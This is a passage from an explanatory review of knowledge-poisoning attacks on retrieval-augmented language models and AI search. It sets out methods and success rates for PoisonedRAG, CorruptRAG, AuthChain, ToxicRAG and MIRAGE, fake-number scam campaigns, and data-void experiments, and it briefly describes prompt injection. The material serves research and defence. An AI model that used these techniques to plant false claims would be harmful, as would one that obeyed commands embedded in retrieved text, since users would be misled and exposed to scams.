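# Poisoned documents and context-following in retrieval-augmented language models

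## Retrieved documents, stored knowledge and the choice between them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Before the model answers, a search component fetches documents relevant to the question, and software adds them to the model's input. Chatbots that search the web and company assistants that answer from internal files both work this way. The answer therefore depends partly on whoever wrote the documents. In an attack that security researchers call knowledge poisoning, someone adds or alters a document in the searched collection to try to make the model give an answer of their choosing.

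### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks which animal was the first to orbit the Earth. The answer is Laika, the dog that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, set out the steps that lead from such a question to a reply. The system starts with a collection of documents, which may mix public pages from Wikipedia or Reddit with private records such as a hospital's notes. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well. A component called the retriever then scores each document by its closeness to the question, often with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

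sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖)

Here e_q is the vector of the question and e_d is the vector of the document. The retriever keeps the k documents with the highest scores, called the "top-k", and k is usually small. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used the top three from a collection of about 19,600 sentences. Software combines instructions, the retrieved documents and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes its answer from that prompt.

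No step in this sequence checks whether a document is true. A page naming Laika can score about as well as one naming Albert II, a monkey that flew on an American rocket in 1949 without reaching orbit, because both pages are about early animals in space. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced Laika with Albert II in web search results. All 14 models they tested named Laika unaided, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

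### Two sources for one answer

The model in this example could answer from its parametric knowledge or its context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its trained weights, without any document. Context is the text in its input for this question, here mainly the retrieved documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the method, combined the two because people can inspect and revise a store of documents far more easily than a set of weights.

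When retrieved documents disagree with the model's stored knowledge, researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from contradictions among the retrieved documents and from inconsistencies within the model's own knowledge, which appear when the model answers differently worded versions of the same question differently. A planted document, meaning one that an attacker wrote or altered, can contradict both the model's knowledge and the honest documents retrieved with it. The model's deference to a claim in the context is how strongly that claim influences its answer.

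Whether deference helps depends on which source is right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, sort questions by whether the model's unaided answer is correct and whether the context is, which gives four cases:

| | Context correct | Context false |
|---|---|---|
| **Own answer correct** | Either source gives the right answer | Own knowledge gives the right answer; deference gives the false one |
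| **Own answer wrong** | Deference corrects the model | Neither source has the right answer; the model does best to abstain |

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by replying that the information is insufficient. In the bottom right case, a false document cannot help a model that does not know the answer, so accuracy under false contexts can be no higher than accuracy with no context. Huang and colleagues average a model's accuracy under true contexts and its accuracy under false ones. The highest possible score is therefore (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of questions the model answers correctly without any context.

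A model that answers correctly from stored knowledge with probability p = 0.7 averages 0.5 if it always follows the context, because it scores 1 on true contexts and 0 on false ones. If it always ignores the context, it scores 0.7 on both. If it follows only the true contexts, it averages 0.85. These averages weight true and false contexts equally, which makes ignoring the context look better than it would in a well-kept collection, where most documents are presumably sound. But an attacker can choose a particular question and plant a document that gives it a false context.

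### Why builders want deference

Builders have three good reasons to want a model that follows its documents. First, a model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it needs documents for current facts such as today's stock price. Second, an assistant that answers questions about a hospital's patients has to rely on the patient files because they were never in its training data. Third, a citation lets a reader check the answer, provided the answer really came from the cited document. In systems built for these purposes, reliance on the model's own knowledge is a defect. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists "parametric overreliance" among its error types, with an example in which a model worked out a figure from general financial knowledge when it should have reported that it could not answer.

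These benefits are greatest on subjects the model knows least about, where it also has the least knowledge to check a document against. Retrieval may even reduce accuracy on well-known facts. Fasolino's test model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents and 77.6% with clean ones, although the two conditions necessarily used different instructions. A citation shows only where an answer came from, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAG-Stress* that the retrieved text can fully support a wrong answer.

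A model in context-following mode answers from the context even when it contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Builders can produce this mode through instructions, training or an internal control.

The easiest way to control whether a model relies on retrieved documents or its stored knowledge is to put an instruction in the prompt. Fasolino instructed the model to answer only from the supplied context, and to reply that there was not enough information if the context did not contain the answer. Other prompts set different priorities, and *Task Matters* (2025) compares tasks that call for the passage alone, the model's own knowledge alone, or both answers side by side, along with a plain RAG task that states no priority.

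Training changes the weights, so a habit of following context persists whatever the prompt. Developers might reward answers that agree with a supplied passage, or teach a model to search and base its answers on what it finds. They can also train a model to resist bad context. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) includes a model fine-tuned on a mixture of good and bad contexts, with explicit directions for handling conflicts.

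An internal control acts while the model is producing its answer. CK-PLUG, for example, uses shifts in the model's confidence to detect words on which the document and the stored knowledge conflict, then adjusts the probabilities of the candidate words towards one source or the other. Yang and colleagues tried activation steering, which alters the numbers passed between the model's layers. Either method lets an operator change how much the model relies on each source without retraining it.

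### Who can plant a document

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an open or semi-open collection, to which more than one party can write. Many real systems fit this description. Wikis accept edits from strangers, and crawlers copy forum threads and web pages that almost anyone can publish. A company file store takes uploads from many people, and its search software may not record who they are. FAISS, a common vector search library, does not track document ownership or write permissions and leaves both to the surrounding system.

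Someone with legitimate access can do damage with a very small edit. Mohanty and colleagues cite work on an insider who changes a tax deduction in a genuine document from $15,000 to $15,500. In that work's experiments, the document's vectors before and after such edits had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so a check based on vectors has almost nothing to detect. False documents can also appear without an attacker. Huang and colleagues built one of their test sets from Reddit posts by people who were mistaken about the facts.

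An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as their ability to write to it. Arzanipour and colleagues separate black-box attackers, who can only query the system and read its answers, from white-box attackers, who can inspect some or all of its internals. In Mohanty and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker knows the target question and can write to the collection, like anyone who can edit a shared wiki page. An attacker with white-box access to the embedding model could calculate which wording changes would raise a document's ranking.

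Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume an attacker who can put arbitrary text into the collection's sources, for example by editing Wikipedia, but cannot change the user's question or see the language model's parameters. *ToxicRAG* (2026) sets stricter limits. Its attacker can add only one document per target question, cannot delete or alter honest documents, and writes without using the system's prompts, its outputs or the identity of its embedding model.

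Most of these attackers know in advance which question they want the system to answer wrongly. This is easier for a predictable question about a company or a medicine than for an unusual one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these attacks from those aimed at unknown future questions or at records the attacker has yet to discover. It places 31 of 64 attack papers in the second group, though some of those papers describe attempts to extract private data without planting any documents.

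Fasolino's attacker instead rewrites passages after the retriever has chosen them, as someone who had broken into a cache might. Results from this setting show how a model responds to a false document it has been given, but not how an attacker would get that document retrieved. PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack on these systems, has to get its false documents retrieved and then get the model to follow them.

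### False claims and embedded commands

A document can mislead a model with a false claim, such as that Albert II was the first animal in orbit, which succeeds if the model repeats it as fact. It can also contain a command, such as to disregard earlier instructions, which succeeds if the model complies. Security researchers call these embedded commands indirect prompt injection.

The distinction between instructions and claims matters for defence. A builder can tell a model never to follow instructions in retrieved text, with little loss, since the model rarely needs to follow them. The builder can't also tell it to ignore claims, because the system exists to use them. Mohanty and colleagues observe that a planted passage can be fluent and ordinary apart from being false, and that no surface statistic measures falsity. *DRNOISE* (2026) uses such passages to test AI agents that research questions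 over many searches. Each of its 100 tasks adds one ordinary-looking business or reporting document that states a wrong answer and contains no instructions.

Published figures do not always separate prompt injection from poisoning with false information. Zhang and colleagues count prompt injection as a "targeted poisoning" attack because they classify attacks by the attacker's aim, and a command can also produce a chosen wrong answer. They put attacks meant to make the system refuse, for example by replying "I don't know", in a separate class. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction with older terms from computer security, describing false answers as violations of integrity and forced refusals as violations of availability.

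### Counting what went wrong

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which it gives the attacker's answer. Mohanty and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[a(q) = w_q]

where Q is the set of targeted questions, a(q) the system's answer, w_q the wrong answer the attacker wants, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The abstention rate is the share of questions on which the system declines to answer. Adoption, as Fasolino measures it, is the share of answers that contain a value the attacker introduced, whatever else those answers contain.

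These quantities differed widely in Fasolino's experiment. With all three retrieved passages altered, 72.0% of the answers that had been correct with clean documents were no longer correct. Only 15.2% of all answers in that condition contained a planted value, while 62.9% were abstentions. (The categories overlap and have different denominators, so the percentages cannot be added together.) The 72.0% figure alone would greatly overstate how often the attacker's value reached the user. The experiment covered only one model and 37 distinct questions, but this counting problem does not depend on the experiment's size.

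Abstention is also a poor sign that a model has detected a falsehood. In Fasolino's experiment, the model abstained in 57.6% of the answers that contained a planted value, quoting the false figure and then calling the context insufficient. It also abstained in all 147 runs where it was given three true passages on unrelated subjects. Accuracy scores can be wrong too, because a program that searches for the keyword "Paris" will accept "Madrid, not Paris" as a correct location for the Eiffel Tower.

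One change to a system can move these counts by very different amounts. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports a small experiment with Claude Opus 5 in which the researchers added an annotation to a tool's output. Abstentions rose from 11 to 18 out of 36, but the model did not adopt fewer false values (15 out of 24, up from 14), and its correct answers on truthful records fell from 11 to 3 out of 12.

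Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when the context is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) treats abstention as the right response to misleading passages. Huang and colleagues give credit only for the correct answer, which the model must supply from its own knowledge. A model that declines to name the first animal in orbit would pass the first test and fail the second.

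Yes/no questions blur the counts in another way, because every wrong answer to them is also the planted answer. Yang and colleagues dropped 14 such questions from their pool of 432 for this reason. A further complication is that some wrong answers would have been wrong without any attack, so several studies count only questions that the model had already shown it could answer:

| Measure | Questions it covers | What it counts |
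|---|---|---|
| Misleading rate (Zhou and colleagues) | Correct with no documents | Answers that match the planted one and not the true one |
| Override rate (Yang and colleagues) | Correct without the tool in at least two of three attempts | Answers that use the planted content |
| Conditional deference (*DRNOISE*) | Correct with the clean collection | Answers that match the planted value |
| Fooled rate (Fasolino) | Correct with clean documents | All answers that are no longer correct, abstentions included |

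The first two measures count cases where documents displace an answer the model could have given without them. Conditional deference can also include questions the model could never have answered alone, where the planted document overrode honest documents rather than the model's own knowledge. None of the four measures captures the benefit of deference, so Zhou and colleagues also measure how often clean documents lead a model to the right answer on questions it got wrong without them. A model that ignored every document would have a misleading rate near zero but would correct almost none of its mistakes.

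## How a planted document changes an answer

For a planted document to change an answer, the retriever must select it from what may be millions of others, and the language model must then repeat its claim despite any genuine documents retrieved with it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Later attack papers keep the same division under various names, and most defences work by making one condition or the other harder to meet.

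### The two conditions

In formal terms, the attacker chooses planted documents to make the attack success rate as high as possible:

maximise over P: (1/|Q|) Σ 1[LLM(q, R_k(q, D ∪ P)) = w_q]

D is the clean collection and P is the set of planted documents, usually with a fixed maximum per question. R_k(q, D ∪ P) is the k documents that the retriever selects from both sets for question q, and LLM(…) is the answer the model gives after reading them. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for the attack success rate. P enters the formula only through R_k, so a planted document that the retriever does not select has no effect on the answer.

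For a single planted document, the chance of success is roughly a product:

Pr(success) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(answer adopted, given retrieval)

A planted document that is retrieved 90% of the time and changes the answer in half of those cases succeeds 45% of the time overall, the same as one retrieved half the time that changes the answer in 90% of those cases. Some papers report only how often a retrieved document changes the answer as their success rate, so readers have to multiply that figure by the retrieval rate before comparing it with other results.

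The two conditions can also conflict. A document that only repeats the question is as similar to it as possible, but gives the model no answer to adopt. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts. A language model wrote a short passage presenting the wrong answer as fact, and a second piece of text raised the document's similarity to the question. The second piece was the question itself in the black-box setting and wording optimised with the retriever's parameters in the white-box setting.

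### PoisonedRAG, the first demonstration

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. For each question, they planted five texts, and the retriever returned five texts in total. In the black-box setting, PaLM 2, then one of Google's main models, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The success rate was 99% on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from more than one page, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which has 8.8 million web passages. PaLM 2 is no longer available, but the results showed that a handful of planted texts among millions can be enough to change a model's answer.

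The experiment also tested each part of the planted text alone. In the table, "retrieved" is the share of the five retrieved texts that the attacker planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: retrieved | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: retrieved | HotpotQA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| False passage only | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

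Repeating the question filled the model's context with planted text but changed almost nothing. Getting the false passage retrieved required extra measures on Natural Questions but not on HotpotQA, where a plainly written false page, with no attempt to influence the ranking, worked as well as the full attack.

Most of this success depended on how many of the retrieved texts were planted. When the researchers fixed the number of planted texts among the five retrieved, success on Natural Questions rose from 48% with one to 76% with two, 84% with three and 100% with all five. A claim that appears in most of the documents looks well supported, and PoisonedRAG creates that agreement artificially. Retrieving more documents dilutes the planted texts but does not stop the attack. When 50 texts were retrieved and about a tenth of them were planted, it still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

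The prompt in these experiments told the model to answer from the supplied contexts, and to say it did not know if they held no answer. The results therefore do not cover models told to check the documents against their own knowledge. Keyword matching also inflated some of the figures. It gave 97% for GPT-4, while reading the replies by hand gave 92%. In one case the planted text placed its claim "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification before giving the true answer.

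An operator would have had trouble noticing the attack from the system's general behaviour. Planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers.

### Why a planted page can outrank honest ones

Genuine pages are rarely written to answer one particular question. An encyclopedia passage on animals in space might mention Laika in one sentence, among others about monkeys, mice and rockets, and the embedding model represents the whole passage with a single vector. A planted page only about which animal first orbited the Earth will probably have a vector much closer to that question's, which makes it more relevant by the retriever's measure.

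A planted document may also compete with few texts that support the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran an unattacked system on 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each of the five texts retrieved per question supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. The others only touched on the subject, and a planted page can easily displace them.

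Planted documents keep most of this advantage even when the attacker hasn't guessed the user's exact words. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before retrieval, the planted share of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions fell from 0.96 to 0.83, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87%. The question copied into the planted document no longer matches the rephrased one exactly, but the rest of the document is still on the same topic.

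### Changing the answer with one document

Planting five texts for every question takes effort and gives a defender several similar documents to notice. An attacker limited to one document has no other planted texts to support it, and several genuine texts may support the true answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer. That seems too strong as a general rule, given the 0.48 success rate with one planted text in five. Judging by their own count, though, often only one or two of the other four texts would have contained the correct answer, which may explain that rate.

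Their attack, CorruptRAG, limits P in the formula above to exactly one document per question. The planted document mentions the correct answer but describes it as outdated, then presents the attacker's answer as the current one. Genuine documents that contradict it then look outdated, so their agreement counts for less. The attacker has to know the correct answer in advance, but anyone with access to the system can usually get it by asking. One version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template's content as an ordinary statement of knowledge, which is meant to affect related questions as well.

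AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), relies mainly on authority. Its document attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and adds recent dates. It also covers every person, place or event named in the question and the connections between them. When a question requires several facts, each genuine page may contain only one of them, whereas the planted page appears to answer the whole question. With one planted document in each dataset's original collection, the attack's average success rate across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text under the same conditions, averaged about 60%, 45% and 56%.

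A separate experiment measured the effect of the signs of authority. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents and changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one. They compared these altered documents with versions that also had institutional backing and recent dates, while varying the share of correct documents in the context. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

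| Model | Half correct: plain | Half correct: with authority | Three quarters correct: plain | Three quarters correct: with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4o was almost never misled by plain false documents once accurate ones made up three quarters of the context. When the false documents carried signs of authority, it was still wrong nearly half the time with the same share of accurate documents. The experiment did not test the institution's name and the recent date separately, so either could account for much of the effect.

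Complete coverage of a question helps true documents too. When the same researchers reorganised true documents in this way and set them against an equal number of false ones, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 82.0%. The model was responding to how well a document fitted the question.

*ToxicRAG* combines recency with authority. Its single document describes an invented event that overturned the accepted answer and several institutions that then endorsed the new one. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 86–91% of the time against four small models, compared with 30–46% for PoisonedRAG limited to one text. Yet a planted text ranked first for 90% of the questions in the PoisonedRAG runs and only 47% in the ToxicRAG runs. Once a document is retrieved, its content can matter more than its rank. The absolute figures should be treated with caution because the collection held only 115 to 127 genuine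 passages, and the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions.

All three attacks imitate something that a good source might contain. Developers want a model to prefer a new document to its old training data, and a real correction would also explain that the earlier answer is no longer correct. But the date and the institution's name inside a document are only text, so an attacker can make them up.

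### Attacks without a known question

The attacks so far all start from a question the attacker expects someone to ask. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in December 2025, drops this requirement. It assumes an attacker who has seen none of the users' questions, knows nothing about the system's retriever, model or prompt, and can add one document.

The attacker starts with a genuine document, such as a medical guideline. A language model lists its facts and generates questions that readers, from novices to specialists, might ask about them. It then writes a false version of the document and revises it repeatedly. The attacker uses their own retriever and language model in place of the real system to score each draft on how closely it matches the generated questions and how often it produces the false answer. The generated questions replace the known question in the formula,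 and the attacker hopes that real questions will resemble them.

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three datasets whose documents are longer than those in the usual benchmarks. GPT-4o mini answered real questions that had been kept out of the construction process. When the attack targeted a single fact, its document reached the top five in 75.7% of trials on biomedical literature, 99.7% on financial reports and 100% on recent events. The reported success rates, in the same order, were 78.3%, 95.8% and 74.8%. These appear to count only trials in which the document was retrieved, since the paper leaves the rate undefined for attacks that were never retrieved. If so, the attack succeeded in about 59%, 96% and 75% of all trials.

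There was a trade-off between the two conditions here as well. On the biomedical data, when the attack was optimised for retrieval alone, the planted document ranked in the top five in 80.3% of trials. It changed the answer in 61.4% of those trials, or 49% of all trials. Adding the second score lowered retrieval to 75.7% but raised overall success to 59%.

Retrieving more documents moved the two factors in opposite directions, and the net effect was close to nothing. The last column multiplies the two before it:

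| Documents retrieved | Planted document among them | Success when retrieved | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

With 20 documents, the model read more legitimate evidence, but the retrieved set also included the planted document more often. Someone looking only at the third column would conclude that retrieving more documents had made the system safer.

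In these trials the attacker chose which fact to falsify but did not know how users would word their questions. Chen and colleagues also tested a harder version, in which one document had to cover questions about any fact in the original. On the biomedical data, the retrieval rate dropped to 40.2%, and the success rate given retrieval dropped to 46.8%. Overall success was about 19% there, 17% on the financial reports and 16% on recent events. A document written to answer many questions loses much of the advantage that a narrow one has over genuine pages. For now, not knowing the wording of a question reduces an attacker's success far less than not knowing its subject.

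### When the collection holds more honest answers

Attacks are difficult to compare across papers because the papers use different questions and models. Zhang and colleagues built the RAG Security Bench to test 13 attacks and 7 defences, including filtering and voting methods, under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a chosen wrong answer, and the rest are designed to produce refusals. Baolei Zhang is the first author of both the benchmark paper and the CorruptRAG paper, so the group was partly testing its own attack.

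The benchmark uses five standard datasets and two expanded versions of each. The researchers added a moderate number of texts containing the correct answers to one version and a large number to the other. GPT-4o-mini answered 100 targeted questions per dataset, using five retrieved texts for each question. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions and, in brackets, the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

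| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.62 (0.96) | 0.11 (0.48) | 0.03 (0.19) |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 0.89 (0.86) | 0.14 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 0.88 (0.95) | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.20 (0.17) |

PoisonedRAG's success rate of 0.62 on the original collection is already well below the 0.97 that Zou and colleagues reported. The benchmark paper attributes the gap mainly to the different language model. Even when nearly all the retrieved texts were planted, GPT-4o-mini often did not give the attacker's answer.

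Adding honest answers then weakened all three attacks, but for different reasons. The fixed-template version of CorruptRAG failed at retrieval, because the added texts were so close to the questions that they pushed it out of the top five. The rewritten version and PoisonedRAG both kept a substantial share of the places in the medium expansion, with PoisonedRAG holding slightly more, yet the rewritten CorruptRAG succeeded more than four times as often. That difference has to come from the generation condition. Its claim that the true answer was outdated apparently still worked when the context contained several texts with that answer. (The benchmark's introduction credits the template version with this resilience, but the detailed results show that it belongs to the rewritten one.)

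However, the benchmark evidently gave CorruptRAG five planted texts per question too, since its retrieval scores on the original collection would be impossible with fewer. A single planted text would presumably have done worse against the expanded collections.

Ordinary redundancy gives operators some protection even if they don't try to detect attacks, but how much it would give in practice is less clear. The researchers added texts that closely answered the targeted questions, whereas a normal collection grows mostly by adding pages about other things. Redundancy is also hardest to get on specialised or recent subjects, where retrieval is most useful, because few people have written about them.

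The benchmark also reversed an early comparison between false claims and embedded commands. Zou and colleagues had found that a simple prompt injection had a success rate of 0.62 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.97 for PoisonedRAG. In the benchmark, the black-box injection had a success rate of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for PoisonedRAG. The planted commands reached the model more often in the later test, and GPT-4o-mini may also have been more likely to follow them, so neither result shows that one attack is generally more effective than the other.

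Other parts of the system also affected the outcome. Among ten language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted poisoned context best, especially when the attack aimed at a chosen wrong answer, although every model was vulnerable to some degree. Systems that retrieve only when they need to were harder to attack because they sometimes read no documents. Attacks were also less effective when the targeted question came at the end of a conversation. The benchmark paper suggests this happened because its system rewrote the question using the conversation before searching, which made the planted texts harder to retrieve. AuthChain also became less effective in conversations, falling from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5. *One Shot Dominance* suggests that the earlier turns may have given the model support for the correct answer during generation. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper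 tested its own directly.

### Retriever, depth, databases and model

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, studied how such design choices combine. They tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, two language models and four ways of splitting documents. They used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results on average, and found that the splitting method had little effect.

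The attack succeeded most often with BM25, a traditional retriever that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Its success rate was about 7 percentage points lower with a vector-based retriever and about 14 points lower with one that follows links between related documents. The attack in this study opened each planted passage with a sentence containing the question, which works particularly well against a retriever that matches words, so a different attack might narrow the gap or change the order.

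Retrieving five documents instead of two made a planted document about 9 points more likely to appear in the context. The effect on the final answer was less consistent and depended on the dataset and the retriever. Retrieving more documents often helped the attacker when the retriever was weak, but did less harm when a better retriever also brought in strong evidence from genuine documents. This is consistent with MIRAGE's overall success, which was nearly constant across retrieval depths, and with the benchmark's finding that retrieving more documents rarely helped attackers once the collection held plenty of correct texts.

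Unusually, the study also tested adding a second database to the poisoned one. When the second database was clean, attack success fell by about 4 points and correct answers rose by 6. Planting the false documents in the second database as well raised attack success by about 6 points, which more than cancelled the benefit. The clean database was a copy of the same dataset, so it repeated genuine texts without adding new evidence. An independently compiled source might help more, but the study did not include one.

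The choice of language model had the largest effect on attack success. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer about 17 points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, abstained 8 points less often, and answered correctly 9 points less often. About half of the additional false answers therefore replaced abstentions, and the rest replaced correct answers, so the lower abstention rate can explain only part of the difference. Pereira and colleagues describe Llama 4 Scout as the more cautious model, but they compared only two models, so its caution and its better resistance could have separate causes.

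## Planted pages in live AI search

The experiments in the previous section mostly used fixed collections that researchers could copy and alter. Nobody has that control over the live web, where an attacker has to publish a page, wait for a search engine to index it and hope that an AI search assistant selects it. The evidence about live search comes from people who planted pages as a test, people who discovered pages planted by scammers, and audits that count unreliable sources whatever their origin, so the figures measure different things.

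### A hot-dog champion and fake support lines

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a single article on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article was about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the trick took 20 minutes, after which ChatGPT and Google named him as the champion. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he tried it because of a tip that people were already manipulating AI answers with simple blog posts.

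Gizmodo later found that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, no longer named any champion, and that ChatGPT had apparently dropped the claim too. Those changes followed wide publicity about this one page, so they are weak evidence of how long a claim from an unexposed page would last.

Scammers have planted telephone numbers in much the same way. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described a campaign that put fake airline support numbers on blogs and on compromised government and university sites. In Aurascape's tests, the search assistant Perplexity gave out a false reservations number for Emirates, and AI Overviews also returned fake numbers. Gizmodo could not reproduce the result in quick tests of its own. Graphika, which investigates online manipulation, found an AI Overview that listed a scam number as a main contact alongside genuine advice.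 The scammers in that case targeted people looking for a number to report a fraud.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a wider operation, apparently the one also reported as Dark Sourcery. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search sent users to fake call centres posing as airlines, travel platforms and banks. These cases show that deployed assistants repeat planted phone numbers, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people asked or how many planted pages the assistants didn't use.

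### An invented concept, cited within a week

Measuring a rate requires planting pages and then asking a fixed set of questions. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with ten services: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones. They first collected 17,211 citations to learn which sites each service cited most, and many of those sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers tried 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account.

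They then posted 27 articles on nine such platforms, covering an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an established subject. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, so the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer. The table covers the first seven days.

| Topic | Services that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers with planted wording |
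|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a service first cited a post on that topic, and they exclude services that never cited one. Across all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited a post and 7.5% contained planted wording. These lower figures are closer to what a user would have seen during the week, because the other percentages apply only once a service has found the page.

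Several attempts failed. DeepSeek cited none of the posts, and Qwen cited posts on the other two topics but none on the invented concept. Perplexity cited posts about the concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation, but none of those answers contained the planted wording, so a citation doesn't prove that the model adopted the page's claims.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In a separate test on obscure places, one article on a frequently cited platform always appeared in answers before a matching article on a rarely cited one. None of the forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site were cited within a week. Germain succeeded with a personal website, but his page had no rival, whereas each WordPress post competed with a conflicting article on a frequently cited platform. His site may also have been better established in search engines.

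When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more invented topics, nine led to at least one answer that cited a post or contained planted wording. Across every day and service this time, 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8% contained planted wording. The researchers deleted their original articles after 11 days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later.

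The team also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research technique. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such a service can work but not how reliably.

### Data voids

Liu and colleagues had the most success with a concept that nobody else had written about. Such a concept is a data void, a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material. Language models' training data usually contains little about such subjects either, since it comes from much the same web. Neither honest documents nor the model's parametric knowledge then contradicts a planted page, and the model's best response is to abstain.

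*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways to create a data void, taken from earlier work on search engines. An attacker can exploit breaking news before reporters have covered it, coin a new term, revive an outdated one, reword a familiar concept so that searches miss the usual pages, or encourage people to ask a conspiratorial question that reliable sources have never addressed. One example used a page with the claim that small aircraft are always red, linked to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. A user who had heard the rumour might then ask why so many small aircraft at the show were red.

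The researchers built 56 voids, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They counted a success if the answer used the page's content, cited it or listed it as a source. That happened in 31% of 504 answers, but the rate depended heavily on where the page was:

| Location of the planted page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
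| Established website | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New website, submitted to Google for indexing | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A planted page has no competition in a void, but the attacker still has to get it retrieved. An airline's real phone number is online somewhere, so a fake one has to compete with it and benefits from a well-established host. This may be why the airline scammers used compromised government and university sites.

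The 31% includes answers that warned the user about the source. About 22% of all answers cited or used the planted content without a warning. Phrasing questions skeptically gave users little protection. The attack succeeded on 28% of skeptical questions, compared with 31% of neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Skeptical questions did produce more warnings, which appeared in 41% of the answers that cited or used the page, compared with 16% for neutral questions.

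All 56 subjects were voids, so the experiment can't show how much the void contributed. Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, since their posts did worse on the established subject than on the invented concept. However, the questions differed in other ways too, and posts about the invented product also did poorly, even though it had no earlier coverage. A void seems to help an attacker without guaranteeing success.

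### A comment on a busy thread

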